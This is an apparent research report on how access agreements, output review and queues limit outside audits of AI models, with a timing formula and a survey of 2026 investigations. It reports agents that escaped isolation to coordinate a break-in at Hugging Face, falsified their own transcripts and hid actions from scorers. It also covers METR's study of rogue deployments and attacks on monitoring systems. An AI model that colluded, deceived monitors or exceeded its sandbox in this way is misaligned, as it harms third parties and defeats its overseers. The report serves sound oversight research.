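Green, Kendal and colleagues (2024), in *Setting up output checking processes*, collected advice for data services that run output review. They drew on published work, their own experience and a meeting of 20 people from 15 organisations. The advice is therefore mostly practitioners' judgement, supported by few measurements.

They emphasize training researchers most, which they say has a significant effect on how well review works. OpenSAFELY's list of common problems supports this, although it isn't a test of training. Besides the 30% of rejections for unrounded counts, about 25% are for too little explanation, 20% for small counts the researcher should have removed, 10% for missing underlying data and 10% for the wrong file type. A careful researcher could have fixed nearly all of these problems before submitting.

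Green and colleagues also want services to check less. They recommend reviewing the statistics instead of whole papers, and leaving the quality of the research to the researcher. They advise against routine checks on whether a result falls within the project's approved scope, because a checker can rarely tell. In a project on low pay, for instance, almost any figure on wages, housing or commuting could be relevant. They found evidence of only two cases of results outside a project's scope, both on obviously different subjects. They think it is enough to ask researchers to confirm that their results are in scope. They say a service worried about projects drifting out of scope should first review some outputs at random to see whether the problem is real. If it is, the service should check whether its procedure for changing a project's scope is too slow.

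They disagree with OpenSAFELY's rule on screen sharing. They think services should encourage screen sharing within a project team, because it is very useful to researchers and reduces requests for intermediate results. Someone who sees a table on a screen can only ask questions about it and can't search the data. This argument is weaker for a model audit, where a screenshot of a developer's system prompt or training method could give away the secret by itself.

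Green and colleagues also recommend a single review instead of a quick one for intermediate results and a full one before publication. The two-stage system began as a way to help researchers, but services tightened the first stage until it was nearly as strict as the second. If a service does keep two stages, Green and colleagues say the first must be light, perhaps with one checker who gives researchers the benefit of the doubt. A light first stage might suit an exploratory audit, since intermediate results could go quickly to a few named colleagues under a confidentiality agreement. The risk is that somebody makes an intermediate result public by mistake, as researchers regularly did under the old system.

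Their advice on targets shows how a service's published times can leave out the slowest reviews. They imagine a service that clears 85% of outputs in one day and 10% in three days, while the last 5% take an indefinite time because they need new thinking or a second opinion. The service could promise a response within three days, leave the hard 5% out of its regular figures, and tell those researchers within the three days that it needs longer. This is sensible for economists, nearly all of whose outputs are routine. But an auditor's activations would probably fall in the last 5%, so all she could count on within three days is a note saying that the review needs longer.

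They also warn against generous targets, because response times tend to rise towards whatever limit a service sets. The target should be close to the time the work takes.

### Software that checks tables

The ACRO software ("automatic checking of research outputs") checks for problems while the researcher is still working. A team at the University of the West of England first built it as a trial for Eurostat, the EU's statistics office. The later SACRO project ("semi-automated checking of research outputs") added a viewer for the human checkers and support for more programming languages.

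A researcher using ACRO adds a short prefix to her usual commands. When she requests a table, the software produces it and applies the service's rules at the same time. It tests whether each cell contains enough people, and whether one large contributor, such as the main employer in a small town, accounts for most of a total. It shows which cells fail, and why, beside the table. In SACRO's example, one cell in a table of health by sex and ethnicity represents a single Asian man who has had a heart attack, and the software marks that cell red.

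She can then merge the small groups, drop the table, or ask for an exception and give her reasons. When she submits, the checkers see every file with its colour and still make the decision. A service can also let the software hide small counts automatically, or use it in place of one of the two human checkers.

A check usually takes only minutes, so making it faster would save the researcher little time directly. Reducing rejections should save more. Unrounded counts, small counts left in and missing underlying data together cause about 60% of OpenSAFELY's rejections, and software of this kind could deal with most of these problems before submission. At a service with a backlog, such as ONS, faster checks would also shorten the queue. However, members of the public whom the SACRO team consulted worried that checkers might pay less attention to a file the software had already marked green.

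The biggest relevant trial was at ONS, which has more than 800 projects and has two people check every output by hand. DARE UK, a publicly funded programme that develops secure data centres, describes the 14-month project in *SOAR*. The project had £46,760 of funding and was meant to test whether the software could work at ONS and to compare how well the software and the human checkers spotted risks. According to DARE UK, in the first months the ONS team got the Python version and the viewer running inside its service and recruited three outside organisations as testers. The team also found compatibility problems with the versions for Stata and R, two widely used statistics packages.

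DARE UK announced the final reports from SOAR and five other projects in mid-2026. According to the announcement, the remaining barriers have more to do with governance, policy and coordination than with technology alone. The announcement gives no figure for time saved, so the case for a faster turnaround is still based on how the software works rather than on a measured result.

Ordinary use has also revealed problems that the developers didn't find in testing. In *Testing SACRO in the wild*, Green reports that some users' statistics software was too old. SACRO also couldn't interpret a common Stata command that prepares the data and fits a model in one step, so users had to split it into two. Her team has since begun a survey of researchers that includes questions about turnaround. DARE UK's *SOCRATES* describes a separate trial at the UK Data Service, with funding of £313,441 over 15 months.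 The trial should provide evidence on efficiency, but it was still running when the SOAR report came out.

### Activations, probes and trained models

All of these rules start from a count of people. OpenSAFELY removes counts of 7 or fewer, and HIC requires groups of at least 5. The policy from England's Department for Education (DfE, 2026) has separate rules for data on children in need, children in care and university students.

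The developer's main fear is that an activation will reveal something about the model. Reviewers can't use a minimum group size to check for this, because an activation isn't a statistic about a group of people.

Limits on file size and format don't help much either. OpenSAFELY accepts tables of up to 5,000 rows and files of up to 16 megabytes. In the lie-detection study by Goyal and colleagues, one layer's activations for 3,000 transcripts came to 768,000 numbers. With eight characters per number and one row per transcript, the file would be about 6 megabytes and meet both limits. The checker would still have no rule for deciding whether it was safe.

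A probe raises a different problem because it is a small trained model. ONS lets researchers use machine learning if they take out only tables, charts, written reports or code, but nobody may take a model file out or bring one in. Under that rule, an auditor could release a table of her probe's scores but not the probe. She also couldn't bring in a probe or sparse autoencoder she had trained elsewhere, so she would have to spend part of the audit training one inside.

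Services that release trained models have to test them one at a time, because a model can contain patients' details that a reviewer can't find by reading its weights. Someone may have hidden the details there, or the model may have memorised its training data by accident. In 2022, 5 of the 22 environments that Kavianpour and colleagues studied allowed the release of trained models, 8 prohibited it and 5 were willing to consider it.

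At HIC, review starts with a form describing the model, which the researcher fills in early and keeps up to date. When the researcher wants to release the model, a technical expert with full access to it tries to extract information about the people in the training data, according to HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*. One standard attack is to try to work out whether a particular person's record was in that data. The expert writes a report, which HIC considers along with the form. DARE UK's *GRAIMATTER*, which summarises an earlier project on the subject, also recommends simulated attacks and warns that some models may not be safe to release.

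Even then, the result may not be decisive. Green and colleagues say that experts mostly agree on which models are definitely safe or definitely unsafe, but that most models probably fall into "a very large area of 'it depends'". The risk also depends on how the model is used. A model that answers a limited number of monitored queries reveals less than one anybody can query without limit. Many data services have no specialist who can make these judgements.

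None of these sources gives a typical time for reviewing a model. Reviewing a table takes minutes, while the steps for reviewing a model suggest days or weeks of skilled work, though this is an inference from the procedure. If it is right, the review itself would take up a larger share of the total time, and waiting for a reviewer a smaller one. Putting reviewers on call would then do much less for an auditor whose reviewer needs a week to run attacks.

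The existing attacks test whether someone could learn about a patient from a model that a researcher wants to release. A model audit would need a further test, because the developer wants to know whether someone could learn about its model from the auditor's results. Passing the first test is little evidence of passing the second. If the training data or test transcripts include real users' conversations, a reviewer might have to run both tests.

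The problem of two similar releases is also harder to manage with a model than with patient data. A checker of patient data compares a new table with earlier ones and looks for small differences. But an outsider might combine many harmless-looking releases about a model to work out part of its internals, so a reviewer would have to consider everything the auditor had already taken out. Each review in a long chain of experiments could then take longer than the one before.

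Few people could review these outputs, because a reviewer must understand interpretability and know which facts about the model are secret. For now, the people who do are mostly the developer's own staff. Green and colleagues advise that when an outside party asks to see results before release, it should have an advisory role and a fixed time to reply. If it insists on a veto because it has special knowledge, they suggest training the data service's staff in that knowledge. For an audit, the developer could brief two independent checkers under a confidentiality agreement and let them make the decisions. Developers may resist this, since many already expect to redact audit reports themselves.

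The auditor can avoid most of this by choosing what she asks to release. This table sorts the outputs she might want to release in a case like the Russian one. The right-hand column is a judgement based on how the services treat the nearest equivalent.

| What the auditor wants to release | Nearest existing rule | Likely review |
|---|---|---|
| Table of prompt edits and how often each reply was in Russian | Tables of counts | Minutes, once everyone has agreed on the columns |
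| Table of probe scores | Summary statistics | Minutes, if the scores don't identify single transcripts |
| A few example replies | Free text, with little guidance | Someone has to read each one |
| Descriptions of activations in words | Free text, with little guidance | Slow, since they may reveal how the model works |
| Raw activations | None | Specialist review, and probably refusal |
| A trained probe or sparse autoencoder | Trained models | Attack tests at HIC, not allowed at ONS |

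Most findings fit in the first two rows if the auditor plans for it. She could release a count, by position in the prompt, of the activation descriptions that mentioned Russian, instead of the descriptions themselves. An outside reader would then have to trust her reading of the descriptions or ask a second auditor inside the boundary to repeat the count.

For outputs lower down the table, early discussion probably saves the most time. Green and colleagues advise researchers to talk to the service's specialists at the start of a project if they plan to train models, and *RELEASE AI* proposes checks at every phase, from planning onwards, for the same reason. An auditor could also rehearse the review before the audit begins by running her code on an open model and submitting the results as a trial request. Nothing in the files would be secret, so the reviewers could take their time deciding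 what they would accept, and she would learn which outputs to redesign before any deadline applied.

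## Outside investigations of AI developers in 2026

Secure data centres publish their rules and some of their waiting times, but these suggest only by analogy how an AI developer would treat an outside auditor. In 2026, a few developers let outsiders examine non-public material, and the outsiders published detailed accounts of what they could and couldn't do. They mainly studied transcripts, model behaviour and company documents, and none of this work was interpretability research. Their accounts are therefore evidence about scope, data requests and redaction, but not about what happens when an auditor has to wait between experiments on a model's internals.

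### Seven questions and a start the same evening

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack.

OpenAI let three outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29 and began work at 6:30 that evening, according to their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

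Project approval at a US statistical agency usually takes months, including vetting. OpenAI's negotiations with the investigators probably lasted no more than about eleven days. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) states that the company took about a week after the July 11 attack to work out what was happening. OpenAI's example suggests that a custodian of sensitive material can approve a project quickly when it wants the work done, although OpenAI had only one project to approve and good reason to hurry.

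The agreement listed seven questions: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they tried to conceal their actions, how they worked together, and whether the hacking benchmark had contributed to the misbehaviour. OpenAI requested the last question. The others closely resemble questions METR had already proposed for similar investigations.

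Most of these questions are broad. Almost anything in a transcript might bear on how an agent reasoned, so the investigators could follow one finding to the next without seeking new approval. The limits on dates and topics were tighter. OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13, although according to its public account, agents had used unauthorised message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's systems after July 13.

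The agreement also excluded questions about whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, or the quality of the company's own investigation and planned fixes.

Because of these exclusions, Wijk and colleagues couldn't pursue at least one promising lead. Agents on the message board received assignments from other agents and may have treated them as instructions. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain this. In the Russian case, the explanation lay in the training, so an agreement like this one would have kept the auditor from finding it.

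### How two days became six

The original plan was for two days on OpenAI's premises. The investigators had no direct access to the company's infrastructure, so they worked on datasets that OpenAI prepared. They began with about 80 transcripts that OpenAI had selected and about 150,000 entries from the message board. At their request, OpenAI added about 200 transcripts and a full set of 1.2 million entries, but the entries arrived late on the last day.

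In the draft they submitted on August 1, the investigators warned that they couldn't draw confident conclusions. They were still unsure how OpenAI had assembled the data and how much was missing, and they'd had very little time with the larger datasets. If the investigation had ended on schedule, the public would have received something like that draft.

On August 3, the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed proposal for the data they would need to be confident they had seen all the relevant activity. They also offered to go ahead without the full data, as long as they could describe the gaps. OpenAI accepted the offer because assembling it all would have taken substantial extra time, and invited them back to ask questions and continue their analysis.

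The visit of August 5 and 6 therefore gave the investigators more time with largely the same material, and they used some of that time to measure how much was missing from the transcripts. They took a random sample of 100 messages and had AI agents search the transcripts for the author of each one. The results suggested that the transcripts contained only a minority of the activity related to the attack. OpenAI repeated the analysis on a larger scale, estimated that the transcripts contained roughly 30% of the activity, and invited the investigators to return and use a more complete set of transcripts.

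On August 15, the investigators received 1,196 more transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. OpenAI had selected the new ones with a simple text search, which it explained to the investigators. They tried to trace another 100 messages, found the exact action behind 93, and linked six more to an agent in the set. They concluded that these agents had produced well over 95% of the activity on the message board. The transcripts captured a little over 90% of that activity because many were incomplete.

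The fuller data also showed that one recurring term in the messages was the name of an agent that had organised much of the other agents' work. The investigators had earlier taken it for a phase of a large project.

The investigators also learned that some agents had falsified small parts of their own transcripts. An earlier search for deception had missed this, but follow-up work turned up examples. The investigators then wrote a new search, ran it on every transcript and found falsified entries in at least 96. They could do this during the same visit because they saw each result as soon as it was ready. If a reviewer had taken a day to clear the first examples, they would have lost half of the two-day visit before they could write the new search.

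| Visit | Data | What the investigators did | What they still lacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 29 to 31 | About 80 transcripts, later 285, and 1.2 million message entries near the end | Interviewed about eight researchers and began a draft | Time with the larger datasets, and knowledge of how OpenAI had selected them |
| August 5 to 6 | The same 285 transcripts and message entries | Began tracing messages to their authors, estimated when actions took place, and searched every transcript for set kinds of behaviour | About 70% of the relevant activity |
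| August 15 to 16 | About 1,300 transcripts | Pieced together the large joint projects and searched for more kinds of behaviour | The main model, most activity outside the agreed dates, and time to read all the results |

The investigators published their account on August 26, 28 days after the agreement. OpenAI responded to the August 1 draft in one day, the August 7 draft in five days and the August 19 draft in one day. These review times are similar to those of secure data centres, although OpenAI was reviewing a whole report and commented on more than confidential details.

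The wait for data was longer. Transcripts selected much as the August 3 proposal had described arrived twelve days after it. When investigators see results on the premises, as they did here, a slow data request can cause a longer delay than output review.

### Running the analysis and reading it

The three investigators couldn't read all 1,300 transcripts themselves, so they had AI agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. Most transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free API credits, which pay for model use, and estimate that they used about $400,000 worth in six days. Few outside auditors could pay that themselves, so a developer that controls the credits has some control over how much an auditor can analyse.

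A developer also controls how fast an auditor can work by limiting how many tokens she can process each minute. The investigators started with a limit of 40 million. At their request, OpenAI raised it to 180 million for the second visit and 400 million for the third.

If the average transcript had 4 million tokens, one search of all 1,300 would process 5.2 billion tokens, which would take 130 minutes at the original limit and 13 minutes at the final one. The investigators ran twelve such searches on the full set, which at those speeds would take 26 hours or 2.6 hours. A low limit therefore delays an auditor much as a queue does. At the original limit, the searches could have taken more than half of a 48-hour visit.

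OpenAI's filters against misuse of GPT-5.6 Sol for hacking also interfered with an analysis of a hacking incident. OpenAI gave the investigators a version without the filters, and they describe that version as crucial. Auditors could ask for such an exemption before they arrive.

Once the computing was fast enough, the investigators didn't have enough time to read all the analysis their AI agents produced, which ran to well over a thousand pages. They couldn't take in much of the output from three of the twelve searches, including the latest search for agents evading security checks. In the sandbagging game, by contrast, the auditors had run out of time to do the experiments.

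The AI analysis also contained mistakes. One agent left a large amount of data out of a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol had itself powered about 5% of the agents in the incident, and the investigators couldn't rule out that it had misled them. They didn't notice it lying, and they say they couldn't have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

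The investigators could work around some of the missing data. The transcripts didn't give a time for each action, and OpenAI said it couldn't reconstruct the times within its limits on time and computing. The investigators estimated them from moments when an agent saw the current time, then asked OpenAI for the exact times of 20 actions. Their estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. A developer can provide 20 numbers much more easily than a whole new dataset, so an auditor may get further by doing most of the work herself and asking only for enough data to check it.

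Wijk and colleagues had a harder time checking details after they left the premises. They write in a footnote that they don't know for sure who gave one agent its assignment, because they had already left when they added that detail. An auditor who expects to write her report elsewhere should verify her examples before she leaves, or arrange a way to send questions afterward.

### No experiments on the main model

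About 95% of the agents ran on an unreleased research model, which the investigators couldn't query. OpenAI told them that it had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident and restricted it from research, so its own researchers couldn't use it either.

The investigators could read what the agents had done and their written reasoning, but they couldn't change a prompt and rerun an agent, so they couldn't do even an experiment as simple as the "champagne" test.

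Without access to the model, Wijk and colleagues had to leave some explanations untested. The agents tried to disguise the record of their actions from the software that scored them, but they apparently did not try to disguise their written reasoning, which a scorer could also have read. The researchers suggest that the agents may have learned to do this in training or picked up the idea from a published paper about the benchmark. An auditor with access could have given some agents the same task without the paper and checked whether they behaved the same way.

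After a serious incident, a developer has good reason to cut off access to a model, and an auditor has equally good reason to study it. Keeping a copy in a secure environment with no outside connection might satisfy both. They would do best to agree on this in advance, since the developer will be under pressure to shut everything down after an incident.

### The investigators and their critics

Wijk and colleagues call the exercise "an excellent precedent for independent third-party investigation of misalignment incidents". They spoke in some depth with nine researchers, found many of them forthcoming, and believe the broader datasets greatly strengthened the report.

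They also acknowledge a conflict, because METR depends on good relations with AI companies and the investigators knew their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future. They say this affected some of their decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, but they stand by their conclusions.

Jackson and Ford credit OpenAI for bringing in outsiders, but they think the limits of the investigation show that the present system is inadequate. Three people had six days to examine a very complicated incident. OpenAI chose the investigators and decided what they could see, although it had financial and institutional interests in the outcome. Greenblatt, the investigator from Redwood, half-jokingly called the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI. Cotra, one of the two from METR, wrote that nobody should have to depend on companies inviting investigators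 voluntarily.

The timeline supports the critics on control. Each return visit needed an invitation, and without the last one the published account would have been based on roughly 30% of the relevant activity. There is less reason to think OpenAI used its control to hide something, because it confirmed how incomplete the earlier transcripts were and then supplied better ones. But another developer could have stopped after two days and still said it had allowed an independent investigation.

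Jackson and Ford don't offer a simple replacement. They note that government control has its own pitfalls and that nobody yet agrees on what a regular system of outside monitoring should look like.

OpenAI also had the right to redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. The private version of the report contained more than 100 word-for-word excerpts from the agents' reasoning. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI removed some details of how it had trained and used the main model. Wijk and colleagues say that the text notes any other redaction that was important to their conclusions.

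### METR's assessments of several developers

Earlier in the year, METR had assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR could therefore test the models' behaviour itself, which the investigators at OpenAI later couldn't do with the main model.

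METR investigated whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly start a small one, but couldn't make it highly robust against the companies' security and monitoring.

The companies decided which of their non-public information METR could disclose, but they had no right to block the report. Under some earlier arrangements, METR had needed a company's approval to publish certain evaluations. A company could still leave the pilot before approving the release of its information, and readers wouldn't have known it had taken part.

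METR acknowledges other compromises. It contested redactions only when it had a fairly strong reason, and it sometimes left out unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to the conclusions. One reader commented, "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation." That may be too strong, since companies benefit from favourable outside assessments, but METR's account gives it some support.

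METR published the report in May, about two months after the assessment period ended. Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that had advised METR on the agreements, described the launch in a note dated May 20. METR expected the risk to grow substantially within months, so the findings were already becoming outdated. Such a delay is tolerable for an assessment that METR designed to repeat periodically, but it would defeat the purpose of an audit that had to finish before a model's release.

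For its next large project, METR studied one company, Anthropic, in much more depth to assess how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, METR (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

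Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the project ran from August 12 to October 29 and took the time of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees. That is about 27 person-weeks, compared with fewer than four for three people spending six days at OpenAI. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) says that METR examined test scores, training compute, staffing data and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

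Anthropic then redacted a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions freely, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

These redactions came after METR had seen the evidence, so METR could still use it to reach its conclusions, but readers can't check much of the reasoning. For example, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR also says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert who saw it might have reached a different conclusion.

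Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but accepts that the investigation required them. He suggests that Congress obtain the full report. A model audit could similarly produce a short public report and a complete version for a regulator. The developer would have to agree to this at the start, because it would have little reason to do so once it knew what the auditor had found.

| | OpenAI incident | Frontier Risk Report | Anthropic's research speed |
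|---|---|---|---|
| Time for the work | 6 days on the premises | 4-week assessment period | 11 weeks |
| Main material | Transcripts, agents' messages, interviews | Internal models, company information | Internal data, surveys, interviews |
| Access to the models studied | None to the main model | Tests of behaviour, with unedited reasoning | No unrestricted access to unreleased models |
| From the end of that time to publication | 10 days | About two months | 7 days |
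| Redaction | Some important details, which the text mentions | None important beyond those the text mentions | A majority of the most informative evidence |

Reports on the two single-company projects came out within ten days of the end of the work, so negotiating redactions doesn't have to take months. The Frontier Risk Report had to satisfy four companies, which may be one reason it took longer.

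The subject of an investigation probably affects redaction more than the investigation's length does. Anthropic had to protect information about how it develops models, while OpenAI mostly had to protect details around an account of what its agents did. An interpretability audit could resemble either case. A finding about which prompts trigger a fault is mainly about behaviour. An explanation based on activations or training data may reveal how the developer built the model, so the auditor should expect more of its supporting evidence to be redacted.

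### Findings from documents and security tests

Outside reviewers can make important findings by reading unredacted documents, without running any experiments. For *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR (2026) read a private version of a report that Anthropic had published in August. Brinsa (2026) compares the two versions in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. Anthropic publicly reported a significant speed-up from AI of less than a factor of 2, but in the private version its central estimate was just below 2 and it considered a higher true figure plausible.

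Using one of the leading indicators in the private report, METR calculated that research had sped up by a factor of 1.97. It agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An auditor who had seen only the public report would have had much less reason to question the company's wording.

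METR (2026) also relied on non-public material for a review it published in May. It judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support the report's conclusion about the same kind of risk. One problem was a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence because of its small sample and the wording of its questions. Work like this suits a secure reading room because a reviewer can list most of her questions after one careful reading and send them to the company together.

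The project closest to exploratory research was a security test. According to METR's list of its publications, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. An attacker usually chooses the next attack after seeing how the last one failed, so the project probably involved long chains of dependent steps. Anthropic gave one person weeks of access, and one of its employees had suggested the collaboration. A developer willing to allow this for its security systems might also allow it for a model's internals, although the danger of exposing the weights would be different.

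### Access that auditors still lack

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have deep access, but none of the published accounts describes outsiders using white-box access to a model.

METR wants regular outside assessments across the industry, with clearer standards for what companies disclose to the assessor and to the public. Such standards would have helped at OpenAI, where the investigators had to work out during the project which data they needed and how to tell whether they had all of it. An agreement could specify in advance how the developer will select the data, how the assessor can test whether anything is missing, and how soon the developer must answer a request.

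Auditors can make it easier for developers to grant fast access by protecting confidential information themselves. METR checks its staff's backgrounds when it hires them and trains them to handle sensitive questions. Only researchers working on a model's evaluation can see its outputs, and they refer to the model by a code name such as "playful-panda". A developer can give an organisation like this access with less preparation than it would need for strangers. However, a researcher with a puzzling result can't freely show it to colleagues outside the evaluation.

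An auditor would need a different kind of access to investigate each topic that OpenAI's agreement left out. To find out whether the incident was part of a pattern, she would need records from other dates and projects. To learn whether the agents would have done something worse, she would have to run the model in new situations. To explain how the behaviour arose in training, she would need the training data and probably earlier versions of the model, and she might want to examine their activations too. She could request the records in one batch, but the other two investigations would probably involve many experiments that she could design only after seeing earlier results.

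## Planning an audit against a deadline: a worked example

An auditor who expects a long chain of experiments should work out whether she can finish in time before she signs an access agreement. She can estimate the total by adding up the time for approval, experiments, output review and amendments:

*T* = *A* + *N*(*w* + *q*) + *c*·*r* + *m*·*a*

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
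| *T* | Total time, in working days of eight hours | The answer |
| *A* | Approval time before the first experiment | 0, then 60 days |
| *N* | Dependent steps in the longest chain | 20 |
| *w* | Working time per step, to design, run and read the experiment | 2 hours |
| *q* | Time each step spends in a queue | 0 or 4 hours |
| *c* | Releases the auditor has to wait for | 0, 1 or 20 |
| *r* | Review time per release | 2 or 5 days |
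| *m* | Amendments that stop the work | 0, later 1 |
| *a* | Time to decide one amendment | 2 or 40 days |

Adding the terms assumes that the waits come one after another. If the auditor has something useful to do during a wait, she should count only the part that delays her work. The value of *c* is 1 if only the conclusion has to leave, and *N* if she sees only released results.

The audit takes 160 person-hours, or 40 hours each for a team of four, the same as the first phase of the sandbagging game that Taylor and colleagues describe. If all four work together on every step, they can complete 20 two-hour steps in that time. The number of steps is an assumption, because nobody has counted the dependent steps in a real audit.

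The 60 days for approval come from one US statistical agency's twelve-week limit for an application, and don't include time for the auditors' background checks. For reviews, 2 days is about the median at OpenSAFELY, and 5 days was the turnaround the Bennett Institute reported for ONS.

### From 5 days to 165

With direct access, the auditors don't have to wait for anyone, so 20 two-hour steps take 5 working days. In an interactive session at a secure facility, the experiments also take 5 days, but the conclusion then goes through a 5-day review, which brings the total to 10.

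Now suppose each job spends four working hours in a queue. Each step then takes six hours instead of two, so 20 steps take 120 hours, or 15 days. The final review brings the total to 20 days.

If the auditors see only released results, they need 20 reviews. These add 40 days to the 5 days of work if each review takes 2 days, and 100 days if each takes 5.

| Arrangement | Work | Queue | Review | Total | With 60 days of approval |
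|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct access | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 65 |
| Interactive session, one 5-day review | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 70 |
| Four-hour queue, results visible inside, no review | 5 | 10 | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| The same queue, one 5-day review | 5 | 10 | 5 | 20 | 80 |
| Review of every result, 2 days each | 5 | 0 | 40 | 45 | 105 |
| Review of every result, 5 days each | 5 | 0 | 100 | 105 | 165 |

Approval is the largest part of every total in the last column except the 165 days, of which reviews take 100. With 20 reviews, total review time exceeds a 60-day approval once each review takes more than 3 days. Before approval time is added, the queue is the largest part of any total that includes one, and reviews are by far the largest part when every result needs a review.

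The auditors do the same 160 person-hours of work in every row. Over 105 days, that work would fill less than 5% of their time, so they would need other projects and have to keep coming back to this one.

### How many steps fit into 20 days

Developers can sign the EU AI Office's *Code of Practice* (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The *Code of Practice* treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Direct access, the interactive session and both versions of the queue meet a 20-day deadline if approval time is excluded, although the queue with a final review has no time to spare. Reviewing every result takes more than twice that long, even at 2 days per result. If the 20 days have to cover approval, every arrangement misses the deadline.

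The Code describes the 20 days as time to design or adapt an evaluation, debug it, run it and analyse the results. It doesn't mention waiting for approval or output review, so an auditor should have the agreement state that the 20 days start when she can run her first experiment. She can also apply for approval before the developer has finished training the model, since a custodian can approve people and methods without it.

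Many evaluators have had less time. Charnock and colleagues note that outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both released in 2025, had only one week. In the example, the audit fits into a week only with direct access.

The formula also gives the longest chain that fits a deadline. With approval in place and 20 days available, the auditors can complete 60 steps in an interactive session with a final review, and 20 with the four-hour queue. If they wait for every result, they can complete 8 steps with 2-day reviews and 3 with 5-day reviews. The Russian case had a chain of only four steps, but it would have taken 21 days with 5-day reviews.

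### Changing the assumptions

The auditors can reduce the number of reviews by testing several hypotheses per round. Suppose they submit each experiment together with a follow-up for each of three likely results. If one of those follow-ups is always the one they need, they complete two steps per review and need 10 reviews instead of 20. They run 40 experiments instead of 20, but with 2-day reviews the total time falls from 45 days to 25, provided they can divide the extra writing among themselves without needing more time.

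The number of experiments grows quickly as the auditors plan further ahead. To prepare three steps at once, they would have to submit 13 experiments per round, because each of the three follow-ups would need three of its own. They will also guess some follow-ups wrong. If the one they need is among those they submitted only half the time, they need about 14 reviews, and the audit takes about 33 days. Guesses are most likely to be wrong when a result is surprising, which is often when the auditors have the most to learn.

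A queue can delay an audit less if some of the waiting happens overnight. Suppose the auditors work from nine to five and each job spends four hours in the queue. They submit a job at eleven, see the result at three and submit the next job at five. That result is ready at nine in the evening, and they read it the next morning. At two steps a day, they finish in 10 days instead of 15. But if every job comes back the next morning, however early they submit it, they complete one step a day. They then need 20 days, and the final review takes them past the deadline.

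One amendment adds 2 days if someone on call can decide it, but 40 if it needs a new eight-week review like those at NCHS, so the 10-day interactive audit would take either 12 days or 50. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free to adjust the scope as issues emerge, and disputes over access to go quickly to an independent mediator. They also recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. A developer would then gain less by delaying an amendment until after the deadline.

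Rejections delay an audit most when it needs many reviews. If reviewers send back a third of submissions, twenty results at 2 days per review take an average of 60 days to clear instead of 40, and the audit takes 65. With a single 5-day review at the end, the same rejection rate adds only 2.5 days on average.

A long chain of reviews is also more likely to include an unusually slow one. At OpenSAFELY, 91% of requests are answered within seven days. If each of 20 requests independently had that chance, the probability that all of them would be answered within a week is 0.91²⁰, or about 15%, so an auditor should expect at least one to take longer.

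The model may change during a long audit. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that major models came out roughly every 110 days. An audit of 105 working days lasts 147 calendar days, so the developer might replace the model before the auditors finish. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) argues that a finding should apply only to the version the evaluators examined, and that they should reassess the finding after an update.

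### Ways to shorten the wait

The table below starts from the slowest case, with 60 days of approval and twenty 5-day reviews, and changes one arrangement at a time. The size of each change is an assumption.

| Arrangement | Term it reduces | Assumed change | Total, down from 165 days | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing approval for vetted auditors | *A* | 60 days to 0 | 105 | Auditors see unrelated secrets or become too close to the developer |
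| Viewing results inside | *c* | 20 reviews to 1 | 70 | Auditors remember or copy secrets |
| Automatic release of simple numbers | *c* | 20 reviews to 5 | 90 | Harmless numbers add up to something sensitive |
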